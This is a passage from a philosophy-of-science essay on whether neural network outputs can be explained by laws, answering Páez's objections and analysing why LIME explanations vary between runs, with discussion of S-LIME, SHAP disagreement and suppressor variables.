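Páez also argues that no single lawlike statement can express how a nonlinear network's inputs relate to its output, because the effect of changing one input depends on the values of the others. Newton's law of gravitation is a counterexample. The force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses, so the effect of adding a kilogram to one body depends on the mass of the other. The wolf formula likewise multiplies snow by fur. Páez is right that a list of a real network's weights does not show how recognisable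 features combine, but Erasmus and colleagues would call that a failure of understanding.

### Whether the weights amount to a law

The most serious objection is that a description of a trained network is not general enough to be a law. Hempel did not count a finite list of singular facts as a law, and according to Páez, a description of a trained network is just a list of the values of individual weights. Páez concludes that "there is nothing general in a trained ML model".

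That is true of the list of weights alone, since "Weight 17 is 0.3" is a fact about one number. But the DN explanation also needs the statement that, for every input x, the output is f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the weights. This statement covers inputs that nobody has ever given the network. Even a small greyscale image, 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels, can take 256⁷⁸⁴ forms, a number with 1,889 digits. Páez makes a similar point earlier in the same chapter, comparing a model to a law of nature because it admits infinitely many pairs of inputs and outputs.

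The wolf formula is still general, although this number is finite and the formula is equivalent to a table with only eight rows. Each row is a general statement rather than a single observation. The row for snow, thick fur and no pointed ears covers every photograph of that kind, whenever someone takes it.

Páez also notes that a trained network is custom-made for one purpose and that its features need not match natural kinds, which are groupings that exist in nature regardless of our interests. This would matter for a law about animals or breast tissue, but a law about the network needs only features that the network's output depends on, even if they are useful for nothing else.

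A different difficulty arises if a trained model is an abstract mathematical object, distinct from any computer that runs it, as Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*. The statement "a function with these parameters gives 'wolf' for this input" would then be a truth of arithmetic, which no observation could refute. We can still meet Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement of testability by adding the premise that a certain computer runs the function without bugs or hardware faults, which we could test by running the computer on new inputs. The explanandum is then what the hospital's computer displayed, which is an ordinary event.

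Buijsman also raises the problem of direction. The wolf formula and the answer "wolf" together entail that the photograph has snow, and this deduction fits the DN form. Yet the classifier's answer does not explain the snow, just as the length of a shadow does not explain the height of a flagpole. Buijsman's solution is that explanations should run from input to output, because the computer must have the input before it can calculate the output. Hempel's form does not include that restriction, so anyone who uses it for networks has to add it.

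With these additions, the DN explanation survives Páez's objections, but it is very uninformative. The same huge premise explains every output of the network, right or wrong, and does not indicate which parts of the image mattered.

### Explanation as unification

In *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, Prasetya accepts that the indefeasibility thesis holds for all four accounts that Erasmus and colleagues discuss, but argues that it fails for a fifth, Philip Kitcher's unificationist account. On this account, science explains by deriving many phenomena from a few patterns of argument. A pattern contains sentences with blanks, such as "Organisms homozygous for A develop P" ("homozygous" means having two copies of the same form of a gene), and instructions for filling the blanks. A set of patterns explains more if it covers a wider range of phenomena, uses fewer kinds of premise and restricts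 more tightly what can fill the blanks. Newtonian mechanics does well on all three criteria, since a few laws cover planets, projectiles and tides, and only quantities such as masses and velocities can fill the blanks.

Prasetya then treats each run of the mammogram classifier as an argument whose blanks take pixel values. The restrictions are tight, but the conclusions concern only breast tissue and the premises include every weight in the network. Prasetya dismisses joining all the weights into a single premise as gerrymandering, and concludes that the classifier has no unifying explanation unless someone can derive the weights from a smaller set of principles.

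Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, concede that a description of one network may explain only that network's outputs and may make our stock of arguments less unified. They answer that a less unifying derivation is still an explanation, though a less impressive one. Kitcher's derivations are deductive, and Prasetya has granted that complexity does not undermine deductive explanations. They add that unification is a standard for whole theories rather than single explanations, and that research on networks meets it to some degree. For example, the mammogram classifier's basic design can also be used to sort pictures into over 1,000 categories, and the same training methods work for many networks.

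If any degree of unification is enough, as the first answer holds, almost every derivation with a reusable pattern counts as an explanation, and Kitcher's account excludes very little. The point about shared designs and training methods concerns a different question, since they help explain how networks in general come to work but do not entail the category of a particular mammogram.

Kitcher's standard is more useful for comparing general statements about one network. The rule "The classifier answers 'wolf' if and only if there is snow and thick fur" covers all eight kinds of photograph with a single premise, so it unifies the answers better than an eight-row table does. This would be true even if the network had a million weights. On Kitcher's account, there is good reason to look for short general rules about a network, and a description of its weights cannot replace them.

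### Whether a network needs a theory

Holmberg rejects DN explanations of networks for another reason. On Holmberg's reading, a DN explanation needs a law deduced from a refutable theory. A neural network is built from labelled examples rather than from a theory of horses or hats, so there is no theory to refute. Holmberg concludes that the network cannot produce a scientifically valid explanation.

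This is a fair objection to treating a network as a scientific explanation of its subject matter. A classifier that recognises great danes contains no tested theory of what makes a dog a great dane. But Erasmus and colleagues want to explain the classifier's outputs, and claims about those are easy to refute. The claim that a wolf classifier answers "wolf" whenever there is snow is false if the classifier gives any other answer for a single snowy photograph of a short-haired dog.

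In Holmberg's own study, the ten participants did not know which categories the classifier had. Two of them used post hoc explanations to look for reasons why it had labelled a horse "great dane", and concluded that it had no category for horses. This general claim about the classifier was correct. The explanations suggested it, but the classifier's list of categories is the evidence that establishes it.

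### The argument against statistical laws

Erasmus and colleagues use Hempel's inductive-statistical (IS) form to explain why the mammogram classifier is accurate. They treat details of the training process as the statistical laws and the nature of the training data as the particular facts. In their account, these explain the accuracy if together they make accurate outputs probable. Páez objects that the IS form explains individual events, not accuracy rates, and that it is unclear how details of training could be laws.

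Buijsman describes some face recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin and had been trained mainly on light-skinned faces. Making the training data more representative greatly reduced the gap in accuracy. A statistical law relating a group's share of the training data to accuracy for that group could explain such a gap. But this law would be about what training produces, and would not explain why a system misidentified a particular person.

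An accuracy rate by itself is a poor candidate for a law about a network, because it depends on the setting as well as the network. The mammogram classifier agreed with experts on 77 per cent of images in testing and 90 per cent after the hospital began using it.

Páez also has a more general argument that no IS explanation of a single output can work. It has seven steps:

1. A statistical law about a network's outputs must link them either to classes of input or to features of the input.
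2. A law that links outputs to classes of input only restates that the network is reliable.
3. To state a law that links outputs to features, someone must identify the features that correlate strongly with the correct output.
4. The features that LIME picks out for one image do not carry over to similar images.
5. LIME's results can also differ from one round of sampling to the next.
6. Therefore, nobody can state a true law that links outputs to features.
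7. In any case, a conjunction of results about single images would not be a law.

Step 1 leaves out the parameters because a trained classifier does not behave randomly. But a chatbot that samples its words does, and its parameters determine the probabilities. At one point in an answer that Yuan and colleagues examined, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent. If the software samples from those probabilities, they form a statistical law about the next word, derived directly from the network. This law could not explain the choice of "know", since Hempel requires a probability close to 1, but one that gave a word a probability of 99 per cent would meet his requirement. For classifiers, step 1 is reasonable as long as "features" includes every property of the input that affects the output, even those we have no word for.

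Páez supports step 2 by arguing that if we already know a cat classifier is reliable, we learn nothing more from being told that it will very probably recognise a cat in a picture of one. This is right for generalisations about inputs the classifier labels correctly, but not for those about systematic errors. For example, we could not infer from a classifier's overall accuracy that it labels most horses "great dane", or that its accuracy differs between light and dark skin.

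Páez also argues that we expect a reliable model's output to be correct because engineers validated the model on test data, so a later inductive argument gives no independent reason to expect it. This argument would also rule out Hempel's own examples. We expect penicillin to cure Jones because it cured earlier patients, and Hempel still counts the statistical law as explaining his recovery. In both medicine and machine learning, people get evidence for statistical laws by testing. If such a law seems to explain too little, the problem is with Hempel's inductive-statistical form of explanation, and Páez mentions that many philosophers now consider both of Hempel's forms outdated.

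So step 2 does not apply to some laws that link outputs to classes of input. However, these laws do little to support the case for post hoc explanations. One can discover that a classifier labels most horses "great dane" by showing it pictures of horses and counting the outputs, without applying LIME to any of the pictures.

Step 7 is true but proves less than Páez needs. Suppose someone runs LIME on ten photographs and reports that snow had the largest weight in each. The report covers only those ten cases, just as "every apple in this basket is red" covers only the apples in the basket. "This classifier relies on snow in all photographs of wolves" is a broader claim, which the ten results might support but another result might refute. Astronomers' records of where Mars was on particular nights also cover only particular cases, but Kepler used them to find laws. Whether LIME's results can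 likewise lead to a law depends on how good they are as evidence.

The argument also has a gap before step 6. Steps 4 and 5 concern LIME, while step 6 concerns what anyone can state by any method. Even if steps 3, 4 and 5 are all true, they show at most that LIME cannot supply the law. Someone could still identify the relevant features by changing them one at a time and rerunning the model. Step 3 depends on whether a law about outputs has to concern correct outputs, step 4 on how far an explanation of one image holds for others, and step 5 on how LIME draws its random copies and how many it uses.

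## How LIME explains an output, and why repeated runs disagree

Step 5 of Páez's argument against statistical laws is that LIME's results can differ from one round of sampling to the next. This is true, and for some networks the differences are large. Whether they count against such laws depends on which steps of the method are random and how much the results still differ when the sample is large.

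### From one input to a set of weights

LIME first describes the input using features a person can recognise. Ribeiro and colleagues use words for text and "superpixels", connected patches of similar pixels, for images. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, so the original input is a row of ones. The choice of features limits what an explanation can contain. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Switching patches on and off cannot reveal this rule because the tone is spread over the whole photograph.

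LIME then makes altered copies of the input by switching off a random selection of features. It deletes words from a text or covers patches of an image with a plain colour. It runs the model on every copy and records the score for the class it is explaining.

Each copy also gets a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original:

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original, z is the copy and D(x, z) is the distance between them. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and therefore which inputs count as the neighbourhood of x. The original has a weight of 1, a copy at distance σ about 0.37, and a copy at distance 2σ about 0.02.

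Finally, LIME fits the surrogate. It looks for the simple model g that solves

argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

where f is the model to be explained and G is the set of permitted surrogates, such as all linear formulas. L measures how badly g imitates f in the neighbourhood, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues use the weighted sum of squared errors over all the copies,

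L = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z′ is the row of ones and zeros that describes the copy z. They set Ω to zero if g uses at most K features and to infinity if it uses more, so K is a strict limit on the length of the explanation. Trying every combination of K features would take too long. LIME therefore picks the features with the lasso, a regression method that brings them in one at a time, starting with the one most strongly correlated with the score. It then calculates the weights of the chosen features by least squares.

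The choice of copies is the only random step. Computing time is the main reason for keeping the set small. On a laptop, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain an output of a random forest (a large collection of decision trees whose predictions are combined) in under three seconds with 5,000 copies, but explaining an output of the image network Inception took around ten minutes.

### The weights in the wolf example

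Suppose we want to explain why the wolf classifier gives a score of 0.9 to a photograph with snow, thick fur and pointed ears. Each of these three features can be kept or removed, so there are only eight possible copies, counting the original, and we can use them all instead of a random sample.

If all eight copies count equally, a feature's weight is the average score of the four copies that have it minus the average score of the four that lack it. For snow, these averages are 0.5 and 0.2, so its weight is 0.3. Fur also gets 0.3, and ears get 0.2. These are the weights in the linear surrogate described earlier.

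A narrower neighbourhood might contain only the original and the three copies that lack a single feature. The score is 0.9 for the original, 0.3 without snow, 0.3 without fur and 0.7 without pointed ears. A linear formula can fit these four scores exactly:

−0.5 + 0.6 × snow + 0.6 × fur + 0.2 × ears

The usual settings for images fall between the two. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the default kernel, which gives a weight of 0.76 to a copy that lacks one of the three features, 0.24 to a copy that lacks two, and almost zero to the copy that lacks all three.

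| Neighbourhood | Snow | Thick fur | Pointed ears |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight copies, equal weights | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| All eight copies, default image kernel | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| The original and single removals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

All three rows are correct. Snow affects the output only when thick fur is present, so its weight depends on how much the copies without thick fur count in the fit. A reported weight for snow is therefore incomplete without the neighbourhood used to calculate it.

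Suppose K is 1, so LIME may name only one feature. Snow and fur enter the classifier's formula in the same way, so a surrogate that uses only snow fits exactly as well as one that uses only fur. But if LIME draws its copies at random, snow will correlate slightly better with the score in some samples and fur in others. By symmetry, LIME will pick each about half the time, whether the sample has a hundred copies or a million. Two people who each run LIME once on the same photograph might therefore get different explanations of why it was classified as a wolf, one naming snow and the other fur.

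### How often runs disagree

Ribeiro and colleagues said the weighting made LIME fairly robust to sampling noise. Later tests were less favourable. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) trained a random forest to distinguish benign from malignant breast tumours, using a standard dataset of 569 cases with 30 measurements each. They ran LIME on one case 100 times, drawing 1,000 new copies each time and asking for five features. Only three features appeared consistently, and their order changed between runs. The other two features varied.

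Zhou and colleagues also tested neural networks. They measured agreement between runs with the Jaccard index, the number of features two runs share divided by the number that appear in either. For a small network trained on the same tumour data, 20 runs on one case had an average index of 0.73 for the top feature and 0.55 for the top five.

Runs disagreed more for a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. The network predicted sepsis in intensive-care patients from 25 measurements at 24 points in time, which LIME treated as 600 separate features. Over 50 test cases, the average index was 0.34 for the top five features and 0.54 for the top feature, so two runs on the same patient would give different top features almost half the time.

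Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, used LIME to explain the outputs of three language models that classify documents. They explained each output with the default 5,000 copies and again with other numbers between 1,000 and 7,000. The new explanations were on average 82 to 84 per cent similar to the default one on two of their datasets and 71.5 per cent similar on IMDB film reviews. The model and the text stayed the same, so all of the difference came from LIME, but these figures do not measure plain repetition because the number of copies also changed. The explanations changed less as the number of copies grew. Burger and colleagues point out that earlier work with only 500 copies had exaggerated the problem.

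Users can measure how unstable their own LIME explanations are. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) proposes running LIME several times on the same case and calculating two percentages. The Variables Stability Index is the average share of features that two runs have in common. If one run selects snow and fur and another selects snow and ears, that pair scores 50 per cent. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often the 95 per cent confidence intervals around the same feature's weight overlap in different runs.

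The index for weights is the weaker of the two because a high value does not show that the weights are precise. Small samples give wide intervals, so if the intervals are accurate, two of them for the same quantity will overlap about 99 per cent of the time at any sample size.

Visani and colleagues applied both indices to a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay. Ten runs on one applicant gave consistent explanations with well-chosen settings, but each run gave a different explanation when the kernel width and the penalty on large weights were poorly chosen.

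### Larger and better samples

The simplest remedy is to use more copies. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so halving it takes four times as many. Zhou and colleagues designed a version of LIME, called S-LIME, that calculates how many copies are enough as it runs.

S-LIME adds a test at each point where the lasso brings in a feature. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the two strongest correlations with the part of the score that the surrogate does not yet explain. S-LIME accepts the leading feature only if

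ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ > Z_α √(2s² / n)

where n is the number of copies, s² is the estimated variance of the difference for a single copy, and Z_α is 1.645 for a 5 per cent error rate. The factor of 2 is there because the test concerns whether a fresh sample would put the two features in the same order, and both samples contain noise. If the lead is too small, S-LIME increases the sample to

n′ = n × (Z_α / Z)²

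where Z is the value that the current sample reached, and starts again. For example, if 1,000 copies give a Z of 0.8, it goes up to about 4,200.

In the wolf example with equal weights, distinguishing snow from pointed ears by this rule takes about 200 copies. The number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so a gap a tenth as large would need about a hundred times as many. Snow and fur have no gap between them, so no sample size can settle their order. Zhou and colleagues anticipate such ties and set a maximum sample size, at which S-LIME stops testing and reports its current result.

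On the sepsis network, the method used up to 100,000 copies per explanation and raised the average Jaccard index from 0.54 to 1.0 for the top feature and from 0.34 to 0.99 for the top five. Most of the disagreement between runs had therefore come from samples that were too small. On the random forest for breast tumours, the first four features became fully stable with up to 10,000 copies, but the fifth still varied between two measurements with nearly equal effects.

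Another approach is to choose the copies deliberately. Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025), in *Green LIME*, observe that many random copies land so far from the original that they get almost no weight in fitting the surrogate, so running the model on them is a waste. They use the statistical theory of experimental design to find the points that make the surrogate's own weights as precise as possible, and place the copies near those points with a little random variation. With a single numerical feature, there are two such points, one on each side of the original.

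Stadler and colleagues tried this on a curve with one input variable, explaining 11 points 100 times each with only ten copies per run. Their surrogates had a lower average error than ordinary LIME's at ten of the 11 points. At one point, the correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the curve rose from 0.39 to 0.96. The result is promising, but it comes from a toy problem with no features to select, and it depends on already having a good kernel width. Stadler and colleagues found theirs by a method that runs LIME many times, which would cancel the reduction in computation for a model that takes a lot of compute to run.

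A user can also remove the randomness altogether by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which "random" copies the computer draws. LIME then gives the same explanation every time, but the explanation is as arbitrary as before, and the user no longer sees any sign of this. A version called DLIME removes the randomness by using real examples from the training data instead of random copies. Visani and colleagues warn that DLIME may approximate the model badly where such examples are scarce.

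Ties between features need a different treatment. If snow and fur matter equally, a user can raise K to 2, or run LIME many times and report how often each feature comes first. A result of about 50 per cent each would show that the two features have equal weight, which is lost if the user reports only one run.

### What LIME settles on

With enough copies, LIME's weights approach fixed values, and mathematicians have worked out what these are. For images, Garreau and Mardaoui show that when the kernel is very wide, the weight of feature j approaches

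2 × (average score of copies with j − average score of all copies)

For snow in the wolf example, this is 2 × (0.5 − 0.35) = 0.3, as before. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives a similar formula for words.

Even when these values are exact, they can mislead, because a feature the output depends on can get a small weight. Garreau and Mardaoui consider a detector that outputs 1 if a certain shape is visible and 0 otherwise, where the shape extends over p patches. With a wide kernel, each of those patches gets a weight of about 1/2ᵖ⁻¹, which is 1/2 for two patches but only 1/16 for five. Yet removing any one of the five would change the output from 1 to 0.

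For tables of numbers, LIME by default divides each column's range into four intervals that contain equal numbers of training examples. Each feature records whether a copy falls in the same interval as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) prove in *Explaining the Explainer* that when this version of LIME is applied to a linear model, its weights converge as the sample grows, are proportional to the model's true coefficients, and are zero for columns the model ignores.

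But the factor of proportionality differs from column to column and depends on the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg give the example of the model

f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂

in which both columns matter equally. At one input, with a kernel width of 1, LIME gave x₁ a weight of about 11.4 and x₂ about −4.1. With a width of 0.53, x₂ dropped out of the explanation. This happens when the weighted average of x₂ among copies in the same quarter as the original equals its average among the others. Being in that quarter then makes no difference to the average score, even though x₂ itself does. More copies would only make LIME omit x₂ more reliably.

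Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the surrogate generally gets the score of the original input wrong, however large the sample, as the equal-weights surrogate does in the wolf example. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), they later find that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that, like decision trees, divide the inputs into regions and give a constant output in each.

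Choosing the neighbourhood is thus a separate problem from sampling. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) drew early attention to several sources of uncertainty in LIME. Zhou and colleagues list these as the random sample, the choice of parameters and variation in the model being explained. S-LIME deals only with the sample. There is also not always a good neighbourhood to choose. Visani and colleagues note that as the number of features grows, all the copies end up at roughly the same distance from the original, so the kernel can no longer distinguish near copies from far ones. When they applied LIME to a credit model with 100 variables, almost all the variables received similarly small weights.

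The theorems give sample sizes that are sufficient but not necessary, so users can only find out how many copies a given output needs by testing. Garreau and Mardaoui's guarantee for images requires a sample size that includes the factor e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, that factor is e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷. The sample size required by the guarantee in *GLIME* (2023) grows exponentially with the number of features. In practice, a few thousand copies are often enough.

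### Explanations that differ for other reasons

Resampling instability, in which the input, model and method stay the same, is easy to confuse with other ways explanations can differ.

LIME can give different explanations for nearly identical inputs, as Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola reported in 2018. Burger and colleagues searched for the worst cases with a program that replaces unimportant words with near-synonyms to change LIME's explanation as much as possible. In one case, a model predicted peptic ulcers from a patient's description of symptoms. The program replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently". The prediction stayed the same, but the word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third place in the explanation to eleventh.

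Part of such a drop may be resampling noise, because LIME draws new copies for each text. Burger and colleagues measured the effect of changing the sample size partly to have a baseline. Unlike a change between two runs on the same input, the drop may also partly reflect a real difference in how the model responds to the two texts. In the wolf example, a faithful explanation has to change when the fur does, because the effect of snow depends on the fur.

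Explanations can also change when someone adds a constant to every input value, as in the experiment by Kindermans and colleagues with two networks that gave identical outputs. The methods they compared were not LIME, but Garreau and Mardaoui's formulas show how LIME would behave. For a linear model, the weight of a patch is the sum, over its pixels, of

coefficient × (pixel value − replacement value)

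By default, the replacement value is the average of the patch. Adding 0.1 to every pixel also raises this average by 0.1, so the weight stays the same. If the user instead covers patches with black, the replacement stays at 0 and the weight generally changes. An attribution compares a feature's presence with its absence, and someone has to decide what counts as absence. The shift shows that the weight can depend on this decision, but it does not make either network less regular.

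Finally, different methods can disagree about the same output. Krishna and colleagues call this the "disagreement problem", and *How can we trust opaque systems?* reports that LIME and its main rival, SHAP, rarely agreed in some studies. SHAP is based on Shapley values from game theory. It starts with no features, adds them one at a time, and averages each feature's contribution over all possible orders. In the wolf example, this gives 0.3 for snow, 0.3 for fur and 0.2 for ears, the same as LIME with equal weights. But if the score depended on three features that all had to be present, SHAP would give each feature a third of the joint effect, while LIME with equal weights would give each a quarter.

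Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments suggest that explanation methods agree less on complicated networks. They compared LIME with integrated gradients, a method that averages a network's sensitivity to each pixel along a path from a blank version of the image to the real one. For a very simple network, the two methods' top five patches had an average Jaccard index of 0.99. For three large networks that classify photographs, the average was between 0.35 and 0.43, so the lists typically shared two or three of their five patches. Random choice would give about 0.05.

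Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) offer an explanation of such disagreements. They show that several well-known methods, including LIME, all fit a simple model to the network's behaviour near an input, but use different neighbourhoods and different measures of error. They also prove a "no free lunch" result, which implies that no single method can give the best approximation in every neighbourhood. The two wolf surrogates illustrate this. The one with weights of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 matches the network exactly on the original and on copies with one part missing, but it is wrong by 0.6 when both snow and fur are missing. The one with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 is wrong by 0.15 on each of the eight copies, but has the smallest total squared error over all of them.

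### Requiring methods to agree

People usually don't know the correct explanation in advance, so *How can we trust opaque systems?* proposes consistency as a condition for trusting an explanation. Each method must be robust, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones. Methods with the same goal must also agree about the same case, to within some tolerance. The paper requires this agreement because methods with different weaknesses are, it argues, unlikely to make the same mistake.

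The requirement that explanations differ between cases is meant to catch methods whose explanations don't depend on the model. As evidence that such methods exist, the paper cites an experiment in which several methods for highlighting the important pixels of an image gave very similar results for a trained network and an untrained one with random weights. Such a method might be perfectly stable and still reveal little about what the network had learned.

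However, this demand fits poorly with the search for laws, because a law explains many different cases in the same way. "There was snow and thick fur" is the right explanation for both a husky on a glacier and a wolf in a snowy forest, though the two photographs may look very different. To allow for this, the paper offers a weaker version of the demand, in which different cases should rarely receive the same explanation. Even that may be too strict for a network that follows a few simple rules.

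Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it appears, because methods that share a flaw can agree and both be wrong. LIME with equal weights and SHAP agree about the wolf photograph because both average over copies with features switched off and reduce the result to one number per feature, which hides the combined effect of snow and fur. The paper acknowledges that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and it restricts the comparison to methods with the same goal. But LIME with a wide kernel and LIME with a narrow one are both used to explain a single output, and they correctly give snow different weights, so the goal would also have to include the neighbourhood.

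The criterion is useful as a warning, because if two methods that are supposed to measure the same thing give different answers, at least one of them needs checking. A better check is to make the change the explanation describes, such as covering the snow, and run the network again.

### Noise in the estimate and laws of the network

Páez's step 5 is therefore true, but it does not support the conclusion that no true law links a network's outputs to features. The sample of copies is part of the estimation method, so redrawing it does not change the network, just as measuring a planet's position again does not change its orbit.

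An experiment by Zhou and colleagues makes the point with a case in which the law is known. They defined a quantity by the exact formula

t = x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃

with no noise of any kind, and drew 1,000 random values of the three variables. They then used the lasso, as LIME does, to rank the variables by importance. In about 20 per cent of runs, it put x₃ ahead of x₂. By construction t follows an exact law that mentions all three variables, and the rankings still varied. Larger samples made them stable. If an inference from unstable rankings to the absence of a law were sound, it would show that this formula does not exist.

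Step 5 does limit what people can know. Someone who has run LIME once on the sepsis network, with 1,000 copies, has little reason to believe that the top feature is the most important one, and should not build a general claim on it. A claim based on many such explanations is even less justified if each comes from a single small sample. The results with S-LIME indicate that more computation usually solves this problem, except where features tie. But a law can still hold when features tie. For example, the law that the classifier outputs "wolf" if and only if there is snow and thick fur includes both features without ranking them.

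Even without noise, LIME can give the same explanation for classifiers that follow different laws. When the copies are weighted equally, LIME gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 for the wolf classifier. It would give the same values for a classifier whose score was simply −0.05 + 0.3 × snow + 0.3 × fur + 0.2 × ears. Yet for a photograph with snow, pointed ears and short fur, the wolf classifier gives a score of 0.3 and the second classifier gives 0.45. Using more copies would not distinguish the two in this neighbourhood, because the explanations are already exact.

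Changing the neighbourhood could distinguish the two classifiers. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the image version of LIME gives a linear model the same weights at every kernel width. As the kernel narrowed, the additive classifier would therefore keep its weight of 0.3 for snow, while the original classifier's weight would rise towards 0.6. This variation is systematic, and it is evidence that a law about the original classifier has to mention a combination of features.

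## Features correlated with the correct label

Páez claims in step 3 of the argument against statistical laws that linking a network's outputs to features requires identifying the features that correlate strongly with the correct output. This is the wrong requirement because a law about a classifier's behaviour must cover its incorrect outputs too. A feature can also help determine an output without correlating with the correct one.

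### Four relations

People who call a feature "important" may have any of four relations in mind:

- The feature correlates with the correct label. Snow does so in a collection of photographs if wolves are more common in the snowy ones than in the rest. This is a fact about the collection, and it would hold even if nobody had trained a classifier.
- The feature correlates with the model's output. Snow does so if the classifier answers "wolf" more often for snowy photographs. This depends on both the model and the collection.
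- The model uses the feature. Changing the feature while keeping the rest of the input fixed then changes the output for at least some inputs. This depends only on the function that the model computes.
- The feature is a cause in the world, as a virus is a cause of a cough. This has nothing to do with any model.

Pointed ears change the invented wolf classifier's score but never its answer. They would still correlate perfectly with the answer "wolf" in a collection where all the furry animals in snow had pointed ears and no other animals did.

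A law of model behaviour can be based on a feature's correlation with the model's output or on the model's use of the feature. Hempel's inductive-statistical form requires only that the output be highly probable given the feature, in the right reference class. Woodward's test concerns what happens when someone changes a variable, so it requires the model to use the feature. Neither requires the feature to correlate with the correct label.

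A reliable model's outputs nearly always match the correct labels, so a feature that correlates with one will usually correlate with the other. One could defend Páez on these grounds, but a reliable model can still be wrong about every input of a rare kind. Suppose that huskies on snow make up 2 in every 100 photographs, and that a classifier identifies all of them as wolves and gets everything else right. It is 98 per cent accurate, but its output never matches the correct label for a husky on snow.

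### Snow, huskies and the classifier's mistakes

The best-known demonstration of LIME depends on this difference. Ribeiro and colleagues built a bad classifier by fitting a linear model to the activity of an early layer in Inception, Google's image network. They showed students ten of its predictions, two of which were wrong. It had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky on snow "wolf". Snow therefore matched the correct label in eight of the ten photographs and the classifier's answer in all ten. A rule that linked snow to the correct label would fail on the two mistakes, which are the most informative cases for working out how the classifier decides.

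By majority vote, three evaluators judged that 12 of the 27 students had named snow or the background before seeing the LIME explanations, and 25 had afterwards. The explanations evidently helped, but the design makes it hard to say how much. No comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, and a second look at a husky on snow might have led a few more students to notice the background. The study also did not include a classifier that ignored snow, so it cannot show whether LIME would have led students to suspect a sound one. The flaw was also easy to see and name, and nearly half of the students had thought of it unaided.

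A feature's correlation with the correct label can also disappear while the model stays the same. Ribeiro and colleagues trained another classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism in a collection of online discussions. It was right 94.0 per cent of the time on held-out messages from that collection, but only 57.3 per cent on websites about the same two subjects. The messages had headers and authors' names that strongly predicted the label, and the websites did not. A version trained after people removed many such features scored 88.6 per cent on the messages and 69.0 per cent on the websites. The original classifier computed the same function in both tests, so a law about that function would have held in both.

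### A feature that helps without predicting anything

A model can also use a feature that has no correlation with the correct label. For example, one microphone might record a voice and traffic noise while another records only the traffic. The second recording contains none of the speech, but subtracting it from the first leaves only the voice.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work through a case of this kind. The correct label y is 1 or −1, and d is noise that is independent of y. The model receives two features,

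x₁ = y + d and x₂ = d

and computes x₁ − x₂, which always equals y. If d is also 1 or −1 with equal probability, there are four equally common cases.

| Label y | Noise d | x₁ | x₂ | Output x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Each value of x₂ occurs once with each label, so x₂ has zero correlation with the label and with the output, which equals the label. But without x₂, the model could be right in at most three of the four cases, because x₁ = 0 occurs with both labels. Changing only x₂ in the second row, from −1 to 1, also changes the output from 1 to −1. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable.

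The law of this model is that its output is x₁ − x₂ for every input. Someone who followed step 3 would look for features that correlate with the correct output, find only x₁, and be unable to state the law or predict how the model fails. If the instrument that measures x₂ broke and always read 0, the four outputs would be 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the model would no longer separate the labels in half the cases. So step 3 is false as a general condition on laws about outputs.

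Suppressors can have large weights in less artificial cases too. Wilming and colleagues derive the best classifier for two features whose noise is correlated but not identical. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, their formula gives the informative feature a weight of about 0.70 and the suppressor a weight of about −0.71. They prove that several popular explanation methods, including integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP, also give the suppressor a non-zero value, and argue that LIME does too. In the second row of the table, SHAP would attribute the whole output to x₂, because x₁ is at its average value of 0.

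Some researchers count this as an error. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically dependent on the label, and many popular methods do badly by that standard. In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that a method must meet this standard before anyone can use it to check a model against expert knowledge, discover new associations or choose what to change in the world.

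For a law about the model, however, the methods that credit x₂ are right, because a faithful account of x₁ − x₂ has to include both terms. Wilming and colleagues favour methods that give the suppressor a value of zero, such as one that computes the covariance between each feature and the output. The zero correctly shows that x₂ does not vary with the output across the data, but anyone who took it to mean that the model ignores x₂ would get the law wrong.

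Haufe and colleagues also argue that such examples make it unclear what it means for a model to "use" a feature. If the noise d changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. In the microphone example, louder traffic leaves the cleaned recording unchanged, but unplugging the second microphone changes it. The formula x₁ − x₂ gives the right answer in both cases, whereas the statement "the model uses x₂" is ambiguous until someone specifies which change they mean.

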